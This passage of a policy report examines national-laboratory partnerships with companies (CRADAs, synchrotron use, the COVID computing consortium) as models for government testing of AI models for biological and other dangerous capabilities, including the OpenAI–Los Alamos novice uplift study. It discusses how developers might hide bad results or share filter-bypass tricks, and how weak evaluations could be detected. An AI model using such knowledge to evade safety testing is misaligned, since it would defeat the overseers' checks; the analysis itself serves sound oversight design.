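BridgeBio has separate CRADAs with the two laboratories, both under its legal name, TheRas. Law Insider's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* reproduces the Livermore agreement. BridgeBio Oncology Therapeutics' *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2026), filed with the company's quarterly report, reproduces the Frederick agreement with many figures blacked out. The parties have amended that agreement nine times, most recently to extend it to September 3, 2026.

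The company pays for much of Frederick's work. An amendment in early 2019 brought its total commitment to $2.6 million and provided for six full-time staff a year. By the August 2024 amendment, the total had reached $15.4 million. These sums exclude any payments the company made to Livermore.

The parties also settled royalties much earlier than NIH did with Taxol, which was already on sale when NIH agreed its royalties. Frederick's contractor granted BridgeBio an exclusive patent licence whose text dates from December 2018, years before human trials. Law Insider's *Patent License Agreement* (2018) includes schedules for royalties, performance and a commercial development plan. A second exclusive licence, summarised in Justia's *Patent License Agreement* (2023), has similar terms. A laboratory can ask for more while the company still needs its help, and performance terms give it grounds to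 object if the company leaves an invention unused.

Several clauses in the Frederick CRADA would suit a safety test better than the DOE terms described earlier. If the company withdraws, Frederick may keep the money it has already received and use it to finish the work. The company must also keep funding the laboratory's staff for a set period. An AI company that disliked the early results could still withdraw its model, but would save little money by doing so.

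The company may not suggest that Frederick endorses any of its products, including those from the project. Each side must also show the other its press releases about the work before issuing them. The agreement encourages both sides to publish scientific papers, though either can ask for a delay to file a patent.

Under Frederick's terms, BridgeBio gets the first chance to patent most joint inventions, but not research tools, a term that covers methods and laboratory equipment. It can still ask for an exclusive licence to those tools. In AI testing, an exception that covered exclusive licences as well as patents would protect shared test methods more simply than a narrow field of use.

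### The trial results so far

All three drugs are in Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety and look for the right dose. BridgeBio Oncology Therapeutics published the results for BBO-8520 on September 8, 2026, in *BBOT Announces New BBO-8520 Data* (2026), and the results for the other two on November 30 in a later release (BridgeBio Oncology Therapeutics, 2026). A patient "responds" if the tumour shrinks by a set amount. "Disease control" also counts patients whose tumours stay about the same size.

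| Treatment | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BBO-8520 alone | Lung cancer with KRAS G12C; no earlier drug against that mutation | 26 of 41 responded (63%) |
| BBO-8520 with the immunotherapy pembrolizumab | The same cancer, after an earlier G12C drug | 53% of 17 responded |
| BBO-11818 alone | Pancreatic cancer with KRAS G12D | 4 of 17 responded (24%); one response unconfirmed |
| BBO-10203 alone | Colorectal cancer with a KRAS mutation; typically three earlier treatments | Disease control in 9 of 16 (56%) |
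| BBO-10203 with chemotherapy and bevacizumab | Colorectal cancer, treated before or not | 5 of 15 responded (33%); three responses unconfirmed |

The results for BBO-8520 alone are the most encouraging, because the group is the largest and no other cancer drug could have caused the responses. They have slipped a little as more patients joined. In January, BridgeBio Oncology Therapeutics' *BBOT Announces New Clinical Data Advancing Its Portfolio* (2026) reported a 65% response rate, with 83% of eligible patients still on treatment after six months. By September, the six-month figure was 75%. The company now plans to focus on combining BBO-8520 with pembrolizumab for patients whose cancer has returned after an earlier G12C drug.

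The combination result for BBO-10203 is much harder to interpret because four of the five responses came from the five patients who had not been treated before, and such patients often respond to chemotherapy anyway. Only one of the other ten responded. BBO-10203 seems easy to tolerate. One of the 24 patients who took it alone had a severe side effect that doctors linked to the drug, compared with 19% of 63 patients for BBO-11818.

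None of these trials has a comparison group, the company chose what to announce, and the FDA has not approved any of the drugs. The larger trials that could show whether patients live longer are still to come.

BridgeBio has also described the laboratories' part in the work inconsistently. On March 5, 2026, its chief executive called all three drugs "internally discovered" in BridgeBio Oncology Therapeutics' *BBOT Reports Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Financial Results* (2026). The next day, another release from BridgeBio Oncology Therapeutics (2026) credited the discovery of BBO-11818 to the company, Frederick and Livermore. The first release was for investors, who value a company more highly if it owns its ideas. An AI company would instead be tempted to exaggerate a laboratory's role to make its model look safer.

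### Pooling data or backing one product

BridgeBio's partnership has produced three drugs in trials, while ATOM has produced software. This does not make the bilateral agreement the better model in general. BridgeBio was willing to pay Frederick $15.4 million because it expected exclusive rights to something it could sell. ATOM's members were building a tool that their competitors could also use, so none of them had the same reason to develop a finished drug with it.

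Shared safety testing is closer to ATOM. GSK competes on the drugs it sells, so it could let others learn from old test results without losing much of its advantage. AI developers likewise compete on what their models can do, and none would lose many customers by sharing the tricks that get past a filter for weapons questions. They could also copy ATOM's compromise by publishing the testing software and keeping the dangerous questions private. Outsiders could not then check a company's claim to have passed, so a national laboratory could hold the questions and run the test on their behalf.

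The comparison is imperfect because AI developers would be sharing more sensitive data than GSK did. A record of how a developer's current model helped someone with a pathogen could embarrass the company far more than a compound that failed in GSK's laboratory years ago, and lawyers or rivals might use it. ATOM also relied heavily on one company's archive. If only one AI developer contributed, the pool would mostly be a list of that developer's weaknesses, so each member should have to contribute comparable data before it can use the pool.

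Testing a particular unreleased model would still look more like BridgeBio's arrangement, with one company, one laboratory and strict confidentiality. The two forms can be combined. A laboratory could sign a separate agreement with each developer for access to its model, with the same clause in each stating which findings go into the common pool and how soon. No developer would then have to share more than its rivals.

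## Companies as users of X-ray sources and supercomputers

GSK and BridgeBio did research jointly with laboratory scientists, but many drug companies want only a laboratory's equipment. A company that books time on an X-ray source does its own research, and the laboratory's staff only help it use the machine. Under the user agreements described earlier, the company pays for the time only if it wants to keep its results private. A laboratory could apply the same rule to tests of AI models, though a developer could then pay to keep a dangerous result private.

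### How X-rays reveal the shape of a protein

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, so chemists want to know the pocket's exact shape. An ordinary microscope cannot show it because the wavelength of visible light is thousands of times longer than the distance between neighboring atoms. X-rays have wavelengths close to that distance.

A single protein molecule scatters too few X-rays to measure, so scientists grow a crystal in which a huge number of copies line up the same way and strengthen one another's signal. As the crystal turns in the beam, a detector records a pattern of spots, and a computer uses the pattern to calculate the positions of the atoms. The pattern doesn't include the relative timing of the scattered waves, which scientists often estimate from a similar protein whose structure they already know.

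The best X-rays for this come from a synchrotron, a ring in which electrons travel at nearly the speed of light and give off X-rays when magnets bend their path. Each beam leads to an experimental station called a beamline. According to DOE Office of Science's *Light Sources Help Discover New Drug Against Melanoma* (2011), users of the synchrotron at SLAC, DOE's laboratory at Stanford, could examine about 20 crystals in an eight-hour shift around 2001 and collect data from one or two. Ten years later they could examine about 100 and collect data from 20 to 30, while controlling the equipment over the internet.

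To design a drug, chemists crystallise the protein with a candidate molecule attached. The structure shows where the molecule touches the protein and where it leaves a gap. They change the molecule to fill the gap, crystallise the new pair and look again.

### Vemurafenib, from structure to approval

Plexxikon, a small company in Berkeley, used this method to develop vemurafenib, a drug for the skin cancer melanoma. About half of melanomas have a mutation in BRAF, an enzyme that passes on growth signals from the RAS proteins, which BridgeBio later targeted. The mutation keeps BRAF active, so the cells go on multiplying.

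*Discovery of a selective inhibitor of oncogenic B-Raf kinase* (Tsai, Lee and colleagues, 2008) reports that Plexxikon screened 20,000 small compounds against enzymes from the same broad family as BRAF. The company found 238 that slowed three of those enzymes by at least 30%, tried to crystallise them with the enzymes, and solved more than 100 structures. One showed a simple compound, 7-azaindole, sitting where the enzyme normally holds ATP, the molecule that supplies its energy. The compound bound weakly, but Plexxikon used it as a starting point.

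The compound barely worked, but from its position the chemists could see where to attach other chemical groups. Some of these groups reached into a small pocket that few other enzymes have. The resulting molecule, PLX4720, halved the activity of mutant BRAF at a concentration of 13 nanomolar. Halving the activity of normal BRAF, which healthy cells need, took about 12 times as much. The starting compound had needed more than 200,000 nanomolar to halve the activity of a related enzyme.

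Plexxikon chose a close relative of that molecule, later named vemurafenib, for human trials because the body's handling of it scaled better in dogs and monkeys. The first capsules put too little of the drug into patients' blood. *Clinical efficacy of a RAF inhibitor needs broad target blockade* (Bollag, Hirth and colleagues, 2010) reports that a new formulation let the body absorb about ten times as much. At the dose the company then chose, tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 26 of 32 patients (81%).

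The drug also had serious limits. Almost a third of patients at that dose developed a type of skin tumour, which doctors removed, and in many patients the melanoma grew back. The review *Approved Small-Molecule ATP-Competitive Kinases Drugs Containing Indole/Azaindole/Oxindole Scaffolds* notes that the FDA approved vemurafenib in 2011 for melanoma with the most common BRAF mutation.

DOE's laboratories supplied the X-rays, the detectors and people who knew how to use them. According to an article by the Advanced Light Source, Lawrence Berkeley's synchrotron, Plexxikon did most of its imaging there and some at SLAC and Argonne. James Holton, the scientist in charge of the beamline, advised the company's crystallographers but stayed out of their research to protect its intellectual property. Plexxikon chose the target, designed the molecules, and worked with the drug company Roche on the later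 development. X-ray imaging could not have revealed the problem with the capsules in advance.

DOE called the laboratories' part in the research "crucial". That is a fair description of synchrotrons in general, but Plexxikon did not depend on any one laboratory, since more than 130 beamlines around the world were studying biological molecules by 2011. The time saved by having the structures is also hard to estimate. In Xconomy's *Promising Skin Cancer Drug Could Be First Big Win for Plexxikon’s* (2010), Peter Hirth of Plexxikon said the company had made about 100 compounds to reach its lead candidate, while a large drug company might make 5,000. This was the company's own estimate, and nobody ran the same project without the X-rays for comparison.

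Plexxikon later went back to the synchrotrons because its drug vemurafenib occasionally seems to speed up other cancers that have a RAS mutation and normal BRAF. The DOE Office of Science's *Translating Basic Biological Research to Cancer Drug Discovery* describes how the company used data from SLAC and Berkeley to look for successors without this effect.

### How publish or pay works in practice

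Plexxikon belonged to a group with guaranteed time on its Berkeley beamline, but it still paid a proprietary fee for every shift. Paying let it keep competitors from seeing which molecules fitted BRAF while it was designing the drug. Once it had a strong candidate, it published the method, and in 2010 it put the structure of vemurafenib attached to BRAF in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. In this case the fee delayed publication rather than preventing it, but Plexxikon would have had much less reason to publish if the drug had failed.

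The rule spares a facility from negotiating with each company over what the public should receive, because taxpayers get either knowledge that anyone can use or payment for the time. Staff still need to know which experiments are proprietary. *APS User Administrative Policies and Procedures* (Davey, Kinzler and Strasser, 2008) compiles the rules for Argonne's synchrotron, the Advanced Photon Source, including how to identify proprietary time.

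A company can also be a regular customer for years and make only some of its findings public. The Advanced Light Source (2020) reported that the biotechnology company Genentech had collected hundreds, if not thousands, of data sets at another Berkeley beamline. The facility publicised one Genentech study, also of BRAF, that could help chemists design better cancer drugs.

### The drug companies' own beamline

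Drug companies have paid for a permanent beamline of their own at Argonne, near Chicago. They formed the Industrial Macromolecular Crystallography Association in 1990 to support it. Its members now include AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb, Merck, Novartis and Pfizer, according to *IMCA-CAT*, a page by the non-profit research organization AUI. The association hires the Hauptman-Woodward Medical Research Institute to manage the facility, so no member runs the equipment that its rivals use.

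The beamline exists for confidential work. Companies outside the association can buy an annual subscription. By IMCA-CAT's count, users solve more than 17,000 structures a year from the beamline's data. A public synchrotron thus produces a large amount of private knowledge, and the public benefits mainly through any drugs that result. In a factsheet, the Advanced Photon Source (2006) credited research at the synchrotron with contributing to Kaletra, an HIV drug from Abbott that the FDA approved in 2000.

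The members of this association share a machine, whereas ATOM's members shared data and software. AI developers could likewise pay jointly for a secure test site at a national laboratory without seeing one another's results. The manager of that site would have to judge its customers' products, whereas a beamline only measures molecules. The companies should therefore not be able to replace the manager because they dislike the findings.

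### The COVID-19 computing consortium

In March 2020, governments, universities and companies set up a scheme that offered free supercomputer time for research on COVID-19. It supported only work that researchers could publish, and offered no paid option for private research.

IBM proposed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to DOE's laboratories over the weekend of March 14, 2020. Three days later Dario Gil, the head of IBM Research, took the idea to Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) names that office, DOE, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and IBM as the consortium's creators. Amazon, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Microsoft, NASA, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute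 joined as founding members.

The president announced the consortium on March 22. The first proposal arrived on March 24, and the first project started two days later. By May 9 researchers had submitted 100 proposals.

The organizers could move this fast because NSF already had an online system, XSEDE, that handled nearly 2,000 requests for computer time a year. Researchers submitted proposals through it, and a panel of scientists judged each project's likely benefit, technical approach, need for a supercomputer and team experience. A second committee, with members from the organizations that owned the machines, then matched each approved project to a computer. Researchers could ask for a system they already knew. They still had to sign the owner's usual access agreement, which typically took only a day or two.

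The members themselves signed no formal contract, but agreed to a short statement that they would provide computing and expertise for free, take part at their own risk, and not try to restrict one another. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *From animation to medicinal plants, COVID-19 HPC Consortium broadens scope* praised the founders for managing this without "sheaves of contracts". But with no agreed rules on intellectual property, the consortium could not take on proprietary work. Brase and colleagues, who helped run it, think this probably reduced its impact, especially on companies' work on treatments.

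By July 2020 the consortium had more than 65 active projects and had been joined by Japan's Fugaku, then the world's fastest supercomputer, according to Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020). By November 2021 it had 43 members and had supported more than 115 projects. Its total capacity had doubled from 300 to 600 petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). NERSC, the supercomputing centre at Lawrence Berkeley, initially set aside up to 1.25 million node hours on its Cori machine. A node hour is one hour on one of the many computers that make up Cori.

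### What the projects produced

By the end of 2021 the projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products. A University of Tennessee team used Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer and Google's cloud to predict which compounds would block the virus. Laboratory tests then identified three approved drugs that made live virus less infectious, and two of the compounds were in clinical trials when Brase and colleagues wrote. A group at Duke University modelled how to split one ventilator between patients with different lungs, and applied to the FDA for emergency authorization. California's health department published another team's forecasts of hospital demand.

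None of this amounts to a proven treatment. One project at Mount Sinai made 35 billion predictions to find about ten promising pairs of drugs, which scientists still had to test in the laboratory. Brase and colleagues call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed" and say that projects on patient care did less well than those in basic science. The patient-care researchers had less experience with supercomputers and struggled to get patient data. *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve*, a Scientific American article in favour of a permanent successor, however, credited modelling of the virus with speeding up vaccine development.

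Nobody can easily work out whether the computing was worth its cost, because the organisers had no time to connect the machines to a common accounting system. The computing also delayed other research that would have used the same staff and computers.

### The proposal for a permanent reserve

In October 2021 the White House published a plan to keep a similar network ready for future emergencies, modelled partly on the merchant ships that the military can call on in wartime. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed an office to run it at $2 million a year and a shared computing platform at another $2 million. By far the largest expense would have been the extra computing capacity, about 20% more than agencies normally use. Members would sign agreements in advance and hold at least one exercise a year.

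The plan also called for a simple way to support proprietary work. Slides from NSF's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* likewise said that companies would not take part in large numbers without intellectual property rules prepared beforehand. Manish Parashar, an NSF official who had helped found the consortium, was still presenting the reserve as a vision in July 2022 (Parashar 2022). It is unclear whether the government has acted on the proposal since.

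### Publish or pay for AI models

A laboratory could test an AI model for free if the developer let it publish the results, and charge the full cost if the developer wanted them kept private. Every developer would get the same offer, and public money would not pay for private market research. Tests with published results could also be quicker. The computing consortium started its first project within days partly because its members had no confidential information to negotiate over, and a developer with a release date may value speed more than a free test.

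Even then, the laboratory would have to withhold dangerous details, but it could publish how the model scored, how the laboratory tested it and how serious the problems were. The laboratory's scientists would have to do the testing themselves, unlike a synchrotron's staff.

The rule's serious weakness is that a developer can pay to keep its results secret. If Plexxikon had kept a structure secret, other chemists might have wasted time repeating its work, but if an AI developer keeps quiet about a model that helps people make pathogens, the public is exposed to a danger it does not know about. Secrecy could also save the developer money, since the hypothetical biology study described earlier would cost at most $1.03 million as sponsored work, while a delayed release could cost far more. Raising the fee would not help much, because the developers with the worst results would have the most reason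 to pay it.

The published results would also be misleading. Developers that expected to pass would choose the free public test, and those that expected trouble would pay for a private one, so the public would see mostly good results. A laboratory could reduce this problem by making developers choose before testing starts and by publishing a list of every model it tests, including those tested privately. People could then ask a developer why it had paid to keep its results private.

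The duty to report serious findings to federal agencies, suggested earlier for CRADAs, should apply regardless of who paid for the test. In the consultation on the computing reserve, Hewlett Packard Enterprise suggested that users should have to share their results but might be allowed to wait for a set period first. That might be enough for less serious findings, and an AI developer could use the time to fix the fault.

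## How often laboratory partnerships succeed

Most partnerships that people cite as precedents were picked after they had succeeded, so they cannot show how often such partnerships succeed. Vemurafenib, for example, is a well-known result of synchrotron research because it reached patients, whereas few people hear of the X-ray work behind drugs that failed.

Even a very low success rate would produce plenty of successful examples, so examples alone can't show how often partnerships succeed. Federal laboratories had 13,271 active cooperative research and development agreements in fiscal year 2020, according to NIST's *Federal Laboratory Technology Transfer, Fiscal Year 2020* (2022). If only one in a thousand led to a famous product, there would still be about 13 such products. For each agency, NIST's summary covers statistics, efforts to reduce paperwork and examples of successful outcomes,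 but not projects that failed.

### One measured success rate

The Defense Department commissioned a study that counted failures as well as successes. A group called TechLink obtained information on 628 of the 645 CRADAs that three military laboratories had completed between 1996 and 2018. According to SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, 168 of those 628, or about 27%, had led to sales by the laboratory's industry partner.

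That is a respectable rate for research, but it may not apply to DOE. The US military bought $4.9 billion of the $8.7 billion in products, so many of the partners probably already had a customer. Companies that work with DOE laboratories more often have to find their own buyers. The sales figures also do not show how much the companies would have sold without a CRADA. TechLink's estimate of a $23 billion economic impact comes from an input-output model, the method Battelle used for the genome project, and has the same weaknesses.

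DOE could estimate its success rate fairly cheaply from the public abstracts that CRADA partners submit at the start of a project. An independent reviewer could draw a random sample of abstracts from ten years ago and find out what became of each project. The sample would include failures because the abstracts were submitted before anyone knew the outcome.

### Agreements, licences and income

The Department of Energy's *Report on Technology Transfer Activities* (2018) counted 734 cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) and 2,395 sponsored projects for non-federal customers in fiscal year 2015, or more than three sponsored projects for every CRADA. It also counted 7,571 user projects, 6,310 active licences and 74 Agreements for Commercializing Technology. If AI companies follow the same pattern, most of their tests will be sponsored projects, which give them more room than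 CRADAs to negotiate secrecy.

In fiscal year 2020, DOE had 4,862 active licences, more than half the federal total. They earned $25 million that year, about 30 cents for every $100 of the $8.4 billion DOE spent on research at its laboratories. The true share was lower, because the $8.4 billion leaves out research that other agencies paid for. All federal laboratories earned $95 million from licences, about 15 cents for every $100 of research.

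Research can be valuable even if it earns little income, as the cell sorter and Taxol show. Income can also depend on a few lucrative licences. Between 2016 and 2020, federal licence income fell by 45% while the number of active licences fell by only 1%.

These figures are old, and the National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026) notes that NIST has not released a newer summary. Some laboratories have published more recent numbers. Sandia signed 72 new CRADAs in fiscal year 2024, the second-highest number in its history, according to R&D World's *Sandia National Laboratories sees surge in R&D agreements* (2024). The National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado had 1,168 active partnership agreements of all kinds that year and valued its 365 new ones at $170 million, according to NREL's *Technology Partnerships*. These numbers show clear demand for the laboratories, but the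 newly signed agreements have no results yet.

### The CRADA boom of the 1990s

The number of CRADAs can rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with their results. *US federal laboratories and their research partners*, a study of NIST's agreements from 1978 to 2014, found that CRADA activity there moves with the business cycle. At DOE in the 1990s, CRADA activity followed the money Congress set aside.

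From 1991, Congress gave DOE's laboratories funds reserved for partnerships with industry, so a scientist could work with a company without spending her programme's research budget. The following figures come from GAO's 2002 review of the 12 DOE laboratories most active in technology transfer. The figures for reserved funds combine separate programmes for the weapons laboratories and the Office of Science, and include some money that paid for technical help to small businesses.

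| Fiscal year | Reserved funds | New CRADAs | Active CRADAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $59 million | 164 | 194 |
| 1995 | $261 million | 424 | 1,088 |
| 1996 | $114 million | 250 | 1,111 |
| 1998 | $71 million | 196 | 838 |
| 2000 | $24 million | 128 | 800 |
| 2001 | $10 million | 166 | 606 |

Congress began to phase out the funds in fiscal year 1996, and the number of new CRADAs fell by 41% that year. The number of active CRADAs took longer to fall because many existing projects still had years to run. In March 1996, again at Congress's direction, DOE closed the headquarters office that promoted technology transfer.

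Congress expected the laboratories to use their regular research budgets for CRADAs that would significantly benefit their own programmes. But research managers doubted that work with companies would directly help them maintain nuclear weapons or do basic science, and were reluctant to pay for it. Active CRADAs at Oak Ridge fell from 256 to 79 in one year. In 2002 the Office of Science funded only five of 12 projects its reviewers had approved. The deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley told GAO that such experiences create "legends" about the difficulty of working with DOE laboratories.

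Some companies were willing to pay for the partnerships. By 2001 the partners were providing 76% of the financial support for CRADAs, and they paid the whole cost of 23% of the agreements. Sponsored projects, for which the customer always pays in full, grew from 350 in 1992 to 1,527 in 2001. Some managers thought the subsidised CRADAs had helped by introducing companies to the laboratories. Managers at several laboratories said that other companies had dropped projects on learning that they would have to pay much or all of the laboratory's costs. This could suggest that those companies had never valued the partnerships much, but many small businesses could not afford to pay.

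The growth in sponsored work did not fully replace what the laboratories had lost. GAO noted that a laboratory usually benefits less from a sponsored project than from a CRADA, because its scientists typically do not work alongside the company's and it normally gets no rights to the inventions.

An AI testing programme that depended on research managers' spare money could run into the same trouble. Testing another organization's model may do little for a manager's own research, so it would be easy to cut. A separate budget would solve that problem, but only until Congress withdrew it. Making testing part of a laboratory's mission may be safer. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory did most of its research for a DOE programme whose mission included working with industry. Its CRADAs grew from 14 to 21 between 1996 and 2001, while the total for the 12 laboratories fell by almost half.

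### Whether the partnerships caused anything

In *Reinventing public R&D* (2001), Jaffe and Lerner used case studies and patent data to examine whether the laws of the 1980s had changed how DOE's laboratories handled their inventions. They also compared the laboratories with research universities. Before the reforms, the laboratories obtained considerably fewer patents per research dollar than the average university. By the late 1990s the two were about equal, according to an NBER summary of the work, *Stimulating Commercialization in Government Laboratories* (1999).

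A laboratory can raise its patent count by patenting trivial ideas, so Jaffe and Lerner checked how often later patents cited the laboratories' patents, a rough measure of their importance. *Privatizing R&D*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the quality of the laboratories' patents stayed constant or rose as their numbers grew, unlike that of the universities' patents. Jaffe and Lerner therefore rejected the conventional view that technology transfer at the laboratories had been a bleak failure.

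The timing suggests that the laws had an effect, and the comparison with universities makes it less likely that a general rise in patenting explains the change. But Congress changed the rules for all of DOE's contractor-run laboratories, so none stayed under the old rules for comparison. Some of the new patents may also cover inventions that scientists would once have published for anyone to use. Even a frequently cited patent does the public little good if nobody turns it into a product.

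*Public science and public innovation* (2011) attributes increased patenting at national laboratories to the financial incentives in the 1986 technology transfer act and to the resources that laboratories devoted to the task. This fits the CRADA boom, in which money mattered more than legal permission.

In *The Influence of Federal Laboratory R&D on Industrial Research*, Adams, Chiang and Jensen (2003) studied what companies gained at 220 industrial research laboratories that worked with federal laboratories. These belonged to 115 firms in chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment and motor vehicles. Company laboratories with a CRADA patented more and spent more on research. After comparing CRADAs with other measures of federal laboratories' influence, Adams and colleagues found that CRADAs were the main way federal laboratories increased companies' patenting and research.

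This is the best evidence that CRADAs help companies, but it is weaker evidence of cause than it may seem, because a company about to expand its research has more reason to seek a CRADA. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as company size, but less well for unannounced plans. The 2002 budget cut could have provided a better test. The Office of Science had approved 12 projects but paid for only five, so a researcher could have followed both groups of companies. Twelve projects would have been too few for a firm answer, but a larger programme with more good applicants than it could fund could choose among them by lottery.

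Adams and colleagues suggest that CRADAs may work better than looser contacts because they have budgets and shared costs, which require effort from both sides. If they are right, an AI company's MOU with DOE will achieve little until a funded contract follows.

### What the auditors found

In the mid-1990s, four contractor-run DOE laboratories took an average of 7.5 months to set up a simple CRADA with one partner. By 2002, managers at several laboratories told GAO that DOE had made major improvements. Los Alamos reported signing agreements an average of about three months after funding was approved. In the hypothetical biology study described earlier, three months would be half the time before the model's release. Foreign-controlled companies could wait up to six months longer while the laboratory consulted the US Trade Representative.

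Managers also complained about the standard terms. Managers at nine of the 12 laboratories considered advance payment an important barrier, mainly for small businesses. Those at seven said the same of the requirement to manufacture in the United States, and some said it caused difficulty for IBM and Procter & Gamble. DOE officials accepted GAO's review as a "reasonable representation" of the laboratories' partnerships and said it gave them a sound basis for planning.

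GAO reported in 2021 that DOE had dealt with barriers to technology transfer, but that its technology transfer office lacked "key tools to objectively assess progress" toward its own goals. Congress had already asked GAO in 2009 to examine how well DOE could measure the effectiveness of its technology transfer.

The 2021 review also found that DOE had not addressed its staff's training needs. In response, the department commissioned an outside study that surveyed about 2,000 employees at six laboratories. According to GAO, the laboratories scored below private high-tech firms in five areas, including employees' skills and creativity. DOE then funded more training, and GAO closed its training recommendation as implemented. The Department of Energy (2025) reported that its technology transfer office grew from 17 people to 70 in four years. A larger staff may get agreements signed faster, but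 DOE would still need better measures to know which ones were worthwhile.

Congress has wider doubts about contractor-run laboratories. In May 2026, Gallo's list of issues of continuing interest included agencies' oversight of the laboratories, the laboratories' competition with private firms, and operating contracts awarded without competition. The last issue matters for safety testing because a contractor with no rival for its contract has less to lose if its tests are poor.

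### Measuring harm prevented

Successful safety tests are harder to measure than commercial partnerships, which usually produce something to count, such as patents or sales. A test that helps prevent an attack may leave much less to count, because the attack never happens. A year without attacks would not prove that the testing worked, since perhaps nobody tried. The National Science Board describes how economists can compare a public investment with what would have happened without it, but attacks with biological or nuclear weapons are too rare for this kind of comparison.

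DOE's usual statistics could make a poor safety programme look better than a good one. A laboratory that signed CRADAs with ten AI developers and missed every dangerous fault would report ten agreements, while a laboratory that found a serious fault in one model and persuaded the developer to fix it would report one agreement, probably with no patent or licence income.

A laboratory can still measure some of the steps toward preventing harm. It could record how many serious faults it found that the developer's testers had missed, how many of those the developer fixed before release, and whether the fixes worked in a second test. The first number is the best measure of what the laboratory contributed, because the developer might otherwise have released the model with those faults. For that number to be reliable, the developer would have to hand over its test results before the laboratory started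 work. Otherwise the developer could claim afterwards that it had already known about every fault.

If a laboratory finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be safe or the test may be weak. The developer could help tell which by sending the laboratory several versions of the model, one with a safeguard secretly removed. If the laboratory's scientists don't notice, neither they nor the developer should put much trust in the test when it finds no problems in the other versions.

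## The OpenAI and Los Alamos study of novices in a biology laboratory

Los Alamos published the results of its study with OpenAI in December 2025, 17 months after announcing the study. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a human protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group did a little better, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

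The study aimed to measure "uplift", or how much better a person performs with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. A much larger later trial with the same aim also found no clear advantage on its main measure.

### How the plan changed

OpenAI and Los Alamos originally planned to test GPT-4o, which could take in speech and images as well as text. A novice could show the model the equipment through a camera and ask what to do next. OpenAI had previously found that GPT-4 gave people "mild uplift" on written tasks about biological threats. But OpenAI pointed out that describing a laboratory procedure is much easier than carrying it out with real samples, so the new study would test practical work.

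The announcements differed on who would take part. OpenAI said the study would include both experts and novices. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) mentioned only experts when it described the test, although it gave the threat from non-experts as the reason for it. According to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024), the first experiment would help someone unskilled in molecular biology engineer *E. coli* bacteria that make insulin.

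The published study was close to the experiment Axios described, but it had no experts, and the participants used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, instead of GPT-4o with voice and video. Leaving out experts matters because they may gain more from AI than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that people with university-level training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. They also have less to learn before they could do something dangerous.

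### Who supplied and paid for what

OpenAI provided the models and explained how they worked, while Los Alamos provided the technical expertise and helped design the experiment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). The laboratory paid for the research from its Laboratory Directed Research and Development programme, which funds projects a laboratory chooses for itself. A Los Alamos fellowship also supported one of the scientists. The laboratory's human-subjects review board approved the study.

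Neither organization has said publicly what kind of agreement they used. It was probably not sponsored work, because Los Alamos itself paid for the research. It could have been a CRADA or a less formal arrangement. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI had a right to review the paper before publication.

### Three days with *E. coli*

The scientists randomly assigned the ten employees to the two groups. Each participant had to put a piece of DNA into *E. coli*, grow the bacteria that had taken it up, and add a chemical that switches on the new gene. The participant then collected the bacteria and prepared a sample. The scientists used a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, to check whether the sample contained proinsulin, the protein from which the body makes insulin.

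This exercise is routine and harmless, but it requires some of the same basic skills as more dangerous work. It took three days, and the scientists scored each day pass or fail, mainly by whether the bacteria had grown overnight. Participants who failed could try a second time.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day 1 on the first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
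| Passed day 2 on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day 3 on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Most of the failures came on the second day. Nine people reached it on their first attempt and five of them failed, but everyone who passed it also passed the third day. Two more people in the internet group and one more in the ChatGPT group finished on their second attempt. The results show no second attempt at the first day for two people in the internet group, so they seem to have resumed at the second day instead of starting over. One person in each group finished all three days but had no proinsulin in the sample.

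The gap between the groups therefore shrank from two people after the first attempt to one after the second. ChatGPT may have helped people succeed sooner without making many more of them succeed in the end. That help would matter less to someone determined to keep trying, as a terrorist might be.

### How little ten people can establish

Researchers usually check results from such small groups with Fisher's exact test. The test assumes that ChatGPT made no difference, so the same four people would have finished on the first attempt whichever group they were in. It then calculates how often random assignment would split those four people between the two groups at least as unevenly as it did here.

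There are 210 ways to choose four people out of ten. In 50 of them, three of the four are in the ChatGPT group, and in another five, all four are. The same numbers apply to the internet group. So if ChatGPT made no difference, there would still be a 52% chance (110 in 210) of a gap at least as large as the one observed. Scientists usually want this figure, the p-value, to be below 5%.

The later results are even weaker. The seven people who finished within two attempts split 4 to 3 between the two groups, the smallest gap possible with an odd number. The five people with confirmed proinsulin also split as evenly as possible, 3 to 2.

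With only five people in each group, only a very large effect could have been statistically significant. Even if everyone with ChatGPT had finished on the first attempt, the result would have been significant only if no more than one person in the internet group had done so. With 20 people in each group and the same proportions, 12 would have finished with ChatGPT and four without, and the p-value would have been about 2%.

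ChatGPT may still have helped. The study was a pilot, and the researchers did not claim to have proved an effect. Los Alamos was less careful. In a July 2025 news article, five months before the numbers were published, it wrote that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors" in complex biological experiments.

### The red button

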